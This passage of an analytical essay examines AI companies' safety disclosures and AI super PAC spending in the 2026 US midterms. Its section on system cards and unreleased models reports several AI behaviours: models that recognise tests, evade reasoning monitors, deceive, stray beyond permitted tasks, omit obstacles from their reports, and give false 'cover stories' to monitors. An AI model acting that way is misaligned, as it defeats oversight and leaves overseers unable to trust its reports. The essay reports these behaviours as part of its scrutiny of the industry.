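The two accounts overlap, because an employee who gives an auditor information the auditor needs may also be breaking a confidentiality rule. Whether that counts as misconduct depends on what OpenAI had agreed to show METR, and the published evidence doesn't settle the question. The dismissals can't have suppressed METR's report, which was already public, and OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and invited METR in. This counts against a cover-up of the incident, but the company may still have wanted less candid dealings with auditors afterwards.

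Later events could help decide between the accounts. The researchers' fears would look better founded if METR's access shrank after October. OpenAI's version would be more believable if METR kept the same access and another employee took over Korbak's role on the same terms. METR could also say whether it received anything it should not have had. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to discuss former employees in public, but it could show the evidence to an independent reviewer.

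### What tobacco companies never published

AI companies regularly publish bad news about their own products. When they release an advanced model, they usually issue a system card, which describes the tests they ran and what they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, in passages quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings weaken the card's reassuring results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Cigarette companies in the 1950s did not sell their products with reports explaining why their safety research might be unreliable.

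OpenAI has also given up sales, at least for a time. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked accounts whose users might have been trying to develop biological weapons with its models (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

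AI company employees also speak more freely than the tobacco companies' scientists, who kept their doubts in memos for decades. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, are not simply copying the tobacco strategy. It is weaker evidence that they disclose everything important. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and a company can publish it for both reasons. Reports of mundane failures are better evidence of candour, because it is hard to see how they help sell a model. For example, OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests the new models more often failed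 to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Laws such as California's SB 53 have also begun to require some disclosure, so newer documents are weaker evidence of a company's willingness to publish than those it released voluntarily.

Disclosure can also come too late to be useful. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without the expected safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google said it considered the release experimental. It later published a report, but British lawmakers still accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Nolan (2025). Before the report came out, people were using the model without being able to see how Google had tested it.

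System cards also contain little information about models that a company keeps internal. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted anyone could release them safely. Some said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports OpenAI's response that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

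The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside can check the tests they describe. But their account doesn't contradict what the companies say in public. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment research quoted an essay by Dario Amodei and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Sam Altman has endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. The two companies seem candid about the kinds of danger they see. Outsiders know much less about how often the failures happen, how severe they are and what the unreleased models can do. A company could be very selective about which of these details it discloses without making a false statement.

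### What outside access would settle

Mills (2026) writes in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that several senators responded to the Axios report by demanding new restrictions, and that Mark Kelly of Arizona called for "independent examiners in these companies". Examiners' ability to distinguish candour from selective disclosure would depend on what the companies let them see.

The most useful record would be a list of every safety test a company started, including those it abandoned. A system card that reports 40 tests is much less reassuring if the company ran 200. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that requiring ethical approval and registration for studies of people would show how much of the research companies attempt goes unpublished, and a register of model tests would do the same for AI. Examiners would also need to rerun some tests themselves, on both public and unreleased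 models, with access to the model's reasoning and as much time as they thought necessary.

Examiners would also need the right to publish without the company's approval, with narrow exceptions for details that would help an attacker. The independent observer of Meta's election research called that project "independence by permission" because Meta had to approve the experiments. Examiners whose access depends on the company's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism. They can also report selectively, particularly if they took up the work because they fear AI, so they should register their tests in advance and publish reassuring results too.

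Until such access exists, people will be tempted to read too much into the absence of leaked documents. Defenders of the industry may say that someone would have revealed a serious hidden danger by now. Critics may answer that the tobacco papers stayed secret for decades, so a lack of leaks is what a successful cover-up looks like. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people would know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 50 people would then have a 36% chance of staying hidden for one year and less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for five. A secret shared by five people would have a 60% chance of staying hidden for all five years.

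The 2% figure is invented, and frightened employees would leak less. But information has often leaked from AI companies, and hundreds of people may work on a single model. The lack of a leaked memo is therefore fairly good evidence that no large AI company is hiding a danger its staff widely regard as proven. It is poor evidence about a result that only a few executives have seen, and no evidence about a study that a lawyer advised the company not to begin.

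## Checking whether the spending changed elections and opinion

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of whether AI money changes what voters and lawmakers do. Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, tried to influence the results. Leading the Future wanted light regulation of AI, and Public First wanted more regulation. Both had to report their spending on candidates to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so the amounts are unusually well documented, but the effects of the spending are much harder to establish.

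### The two networks

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote a single national framework for AI that would override state laws and to oppose politicians who wanted stricter rules. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, lists the network's main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

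The $100 million campaign against AI laws copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few hostile candidates and gave smaller sums to friendly ones in both parties. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) notes that Fairshake had helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency, in 2024.

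Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It also has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. Its best-known supporter is Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind the network, Public First Action, and later gave another $20 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic specified that the first gift could not be used to "influence federal elections".

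Anthropic's money may still help the network's election work despite the condition, because a nonprofit that pays for its policy work with one donor's money has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns. By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had passed about $24.3 million to the three super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whom it doesn't have to name.

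Some Anthropic employees also gave under their own names. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network's lead super PAC, and five colleagues together added about $2.2 million. Four named people supplied nearly all the money for Leading the Future's super PACs, which makes those PACs more open about their donors than Public First's. But Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose donors are undisclosed.

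### Money raised and money spent

By their own account, both networks raised much more than they spent on candidates. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS, a Washington news site, found $50.3 million in the lead super PAC's filing for that period. The larger figure included nonprofits, which don't file such reports. Public First Action said by the end of June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Neither total can be checked against public filings.

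Even the filings have to be read carefully. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million raised by Leading the Future's super PACs seems to count $5 million twice. The total includes $5.5 million for Think Big, but NOTUS shows that $5 million of this was a transfer from Leading the Future itself.

Spending figures are firmer, although they cover different groups and dates.

| What the figure covers | Amount ($ million) | Who counted |
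|---|---|---|
| Both networks, primaries | 50.7 | Sledge |
| Both networks, general election, to late October | 8.5 | The Intercept |
| Leading the Future, whole election cycle | 37.3 | Citation Needed |
| Public First's two party committees, whole cycle | 26.4 | Transformer |
| All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | 79 | White |

The first two figures come from Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The last is from White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. The two networks' full-cycle totals add up to $63.7 million, which leaves about $15 million for smaller groups. These include the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future and Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation. None of the totals includes state elections, where AI companies, mostly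 Meta and Google, had spent more than $20 million by August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Sledge found that only about 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White's guide reports that nearly three quarters of the money went to competitive races, but it combines AI money with a much larger amount of cryptocurrency money and counts close primaries as competitive, so the two figures can both be right. The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries and then largely stayed out of the races that would decide who controlled Congress.

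The networks could have afforded to do more. Leading the Future reported $34 million in cash across its network shortly before the election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. A spokesman for Public First said its rival's biggest backers were "walking away", but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Leading the Future did not comment.

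Leading the Future's payments have also drawn a legal complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that American Mission spent $17.4 million through a new Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big spent $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, told the FEC that this broke the rules on disclosing which consultants, pollsters and advertisers a committee pays. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC lacked enough members to act on the complaint, so nobody has ruled on it. Unlike Public First Action's arrangement, which hides donors, the alleged violation would hide who received the money.

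### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought each other directly in only one expensive race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the state assembly member who had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. By mid-February the group had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking him. Public First's Democratic committee then put $450,000 into supporting him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary, spending against Bores had grown more than sevenfold and spending for him about thirtyfold.

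Published totals for the race range from $21 million to $27 million.

| Who counted | For Bores ($ million) | Against Bores ($ million) | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | 13.2 | 8.2 | The two networks |
| Transformer | 15.0 | Not on the same page | Jobs and Democracy PAC only |
| Stan | About 15 | 8.1 | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | 19 | 8 | All AI super PACs that favour safety rules, and Leading the Future |

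The first figure for Bores is from Citation Needed's *Public First*, and Sledge's combined figure of $21.3 million is close to it. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest figure, mainly because it includes other groups besides Public First. The gap between $13.2 million and $15 million is harder to explain, since both trackers counted the same committee after the race was over. They may have treated amended or overlapping reports differently.

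The side that wanted more regulation outspent Leading the Future by between 1.6 and 2.4 to one, depending on how the spending is counted, and its candidate lost. It is therefore wrong to describe the race as industry money defeating an underfunded safety advocate.

Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, won with 39% of the vote. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Neither AI network had spent heavily on him, though the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support his campaign. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

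The two leading candidates largely agreed about AI safety, so the result is very weak evidence of what voters think of it. It also doesn't show that attacking Bores worked, since Lasher was the favourite and Leading the Future didn't celebrate. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) includes no poll that could separate the effect of the backlash from that of $15 million or more in advertising supporting Bores.

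Leading the Future may still have gained from Bores's defeat. Congress will not have a member who built his career on writing AI safety law, even if Lasher votes as Bores would have. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to see that it would target anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's agreement. Public First wanted to show politicians that it would protect them, but it lost the chance to say it had elected a champion of regulation.

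### The November results

Leading the Future spent heavily on one contested general-election race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the spending at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's later count is $5.2 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. She is the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1998, according to Hunter (2026), in *Annie Andrews pulls off stunning Senate upset in South Carolina*.

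Data centres may have hurt Graham, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, also taking Republican Senate seats in Ohio, Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, as one would expect in a bad year for Republicans even if AI had no effect.

Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but its own record was mixed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost. It also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. In North Carolina's first district, Leading the Future helped Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election,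 and she lost.

In October, before any of these results, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, so Altman wasn't speaking as a rival, but he did have reason to distance the company from an unpopular campaign. His remark is evidence that someone close to the donors was disappointed, but it can't establish what effect the money had.

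Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures proposing various restrictions on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) reports that the data centres lost 40 of them. The 41 places are not a representative sample of the country, because many such measures reach a ballot when local people are already angry about a project.

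### What the polls measure

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, the reverse, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025, according to Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). The 14-point increase followed the release of ChatGPT and came two years before either super PAC network existed.

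People also wanted regulation before the networks began spending. In a 2024 Pew survey, 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question combined safety with data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking mainly about privacy.

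In March 2026 an NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Pew's 50% came from a different question, about how people felt, so the two figures don't show a seven-point rise in concern. A proper test of the networks' effect on opinion would compare answers to the same question from before August 2025 and after November 2026. Even then, other events, including the AI advances of those months, could explain a change.

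"Concern about AI" also combines several worries. Pew found in 2024 that 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Opposition to data centres grew later and faster. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes opinion moving from cautious optimism to a largely negative view because of electricity prices, water use and doubts about how many jobs the centres create. Gallup has found that Americans oppose having them in their own area. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the voters who passed November's ballot measures gave similar reasons and also cited land use and local control. Someone can hold all these views and still think the idea of AI destroying humanity is absurd.

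Fewer polls ask about catastrophe, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI posed a risk to humanity's future. In June 2025 Gallup asked whether AI was the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use for their benefit, or was very different from earlier technologies and threatened to harm humans and society. Each answer got 49%. The lower figure doesn't mean that worry fell between 2023 and 2025, since the Reuters/Ipsos poll offered no reassuring alternative.

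Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th. A voter who wants strict AI rules can still choose a candidate because of the cost of groceries, so a campaign against regulation can succeed without persuading anyone that AI is safe.

The networks' advertisements rarely tried to persuade people of that. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas with advertisements that did not mention AI. Both networks did this, and the names of some of their committees, such as "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy", don't mention AI either. An advertisement that never mentions AI can't directly make the public less worried about it, so any effect this spending had on the debate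 over AI risk mostly had to come through politicians.

Most voters therefore could not tell that AI money was involved, and some might have minded. The progressive firm Data for Progress polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, itself a super PAC, paid for the poll. People also tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote.

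### Why wins and losses are poor evidence

Nobody can observe how the same elections would have gone without the money, so researchers usually compare similar races with and without it. But the networks backed candidates who were likely to win or targeted opponents they particularly wanted to beat, and either choice distorts the comparison.

A committee can build a high win rate by backing candidates who were already likely to win. Leading the Future's candidates won 25 of their 28 primaries by early July, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a republished CNBC article. A committee that backed 50 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning would expect 47 or 48 victories even if its money had no effect. Fairshake reported winning 86 of its 93 races in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026)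 separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

A super PAC's poor record in competitive races is also weak evidence of whether its spending worked. A candidate who lost by two points with its help might have lost by four without it. Committees may also send more money to struggling candidates, which would make spending look harmful even when it helps.

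Sherrod Brown's two elections in Ohio show how easily people can misread a single result. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent $40 million on his race in 2024, he lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. They spent $64 million on his attempt to return in 2026, and he won, which suggests that the money did not decide both races. The different opponent and national mood in 2026 probably mattered more than the advertisements. Leading the Future's donors had only the first result when they chose Fairshake as their model.

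### Looking for deterrence

A super PAC can influence laws without changing any election result. If a legislator sees $8 million spent against Bores and quietly drops a bill, the industry benefits in a way that doesn't show up in election results. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of being targeted. Sledge suggested that Leading the Future spent money in safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill.

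Deterrence would leave some traces. Sponsors might withdraw bills or remove provisions soon after a network threatened them, while sponsors of similar bills elsewhere carried on. States where a network was active might produce fewer AI bills than comparable states. Emails or former staff might reveal that a lawmaker's office had discussed the risk of being targeted. The last would be the most convincing evidence, because the first two could also result from ordinary lobbying or a change in public mood.

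No documented case of this kind has emerged from the 2026 elections, and several events suggest the opposite. Leading the Future said in August 2025 that it would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Within a year, the first three had all enacted AI safety laws. New York did drop mandatory audits, perhaps because legislators feared the spending, but companies were also lobbying for that change.

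Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, kept campaigning on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his state Senate campaign and won in June. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that candidates in both parties were hurrying to distance themselves from data centres their own leaders had courted. Sledge saw general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. These candidates seem to have feared voters more than they feared the industry.

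These examples are biased, because politicians who defy an industry are more likely to tell reporters about it than politicians who give in. Fiefia and Lasher are in the public record, but a hundred other legislators could have decided not to introduce an AI bill without appearing there.

Votes in Congress avoid some of that bias, because members have to take a position. The best example so far is cryptocurrency. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that in September 2026, with Fairshake at its richest and the election weeks away, the Senate voted against advancing the industry's main bill, the Clarity Act, because of Democratic opposition. Fear of the super PAC was not enough to pass the bill, though it may have won some of the votes the bill did get.

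Leading the Future has the same difficulty, because it needs Congress to pass a new law to achieve its stated aim. Blocking bills in Congress only leaves state AI laws in force. The network finished the elections with just over $20 million left, so members of the next Congress will know that it can still spend against them when they vote on preemption. Comparing the votes of members it helped, members it opposed and similar members it ignored would test its influence better than the election results do, provided researchers also account for what each member had said about AI before the network began spending.
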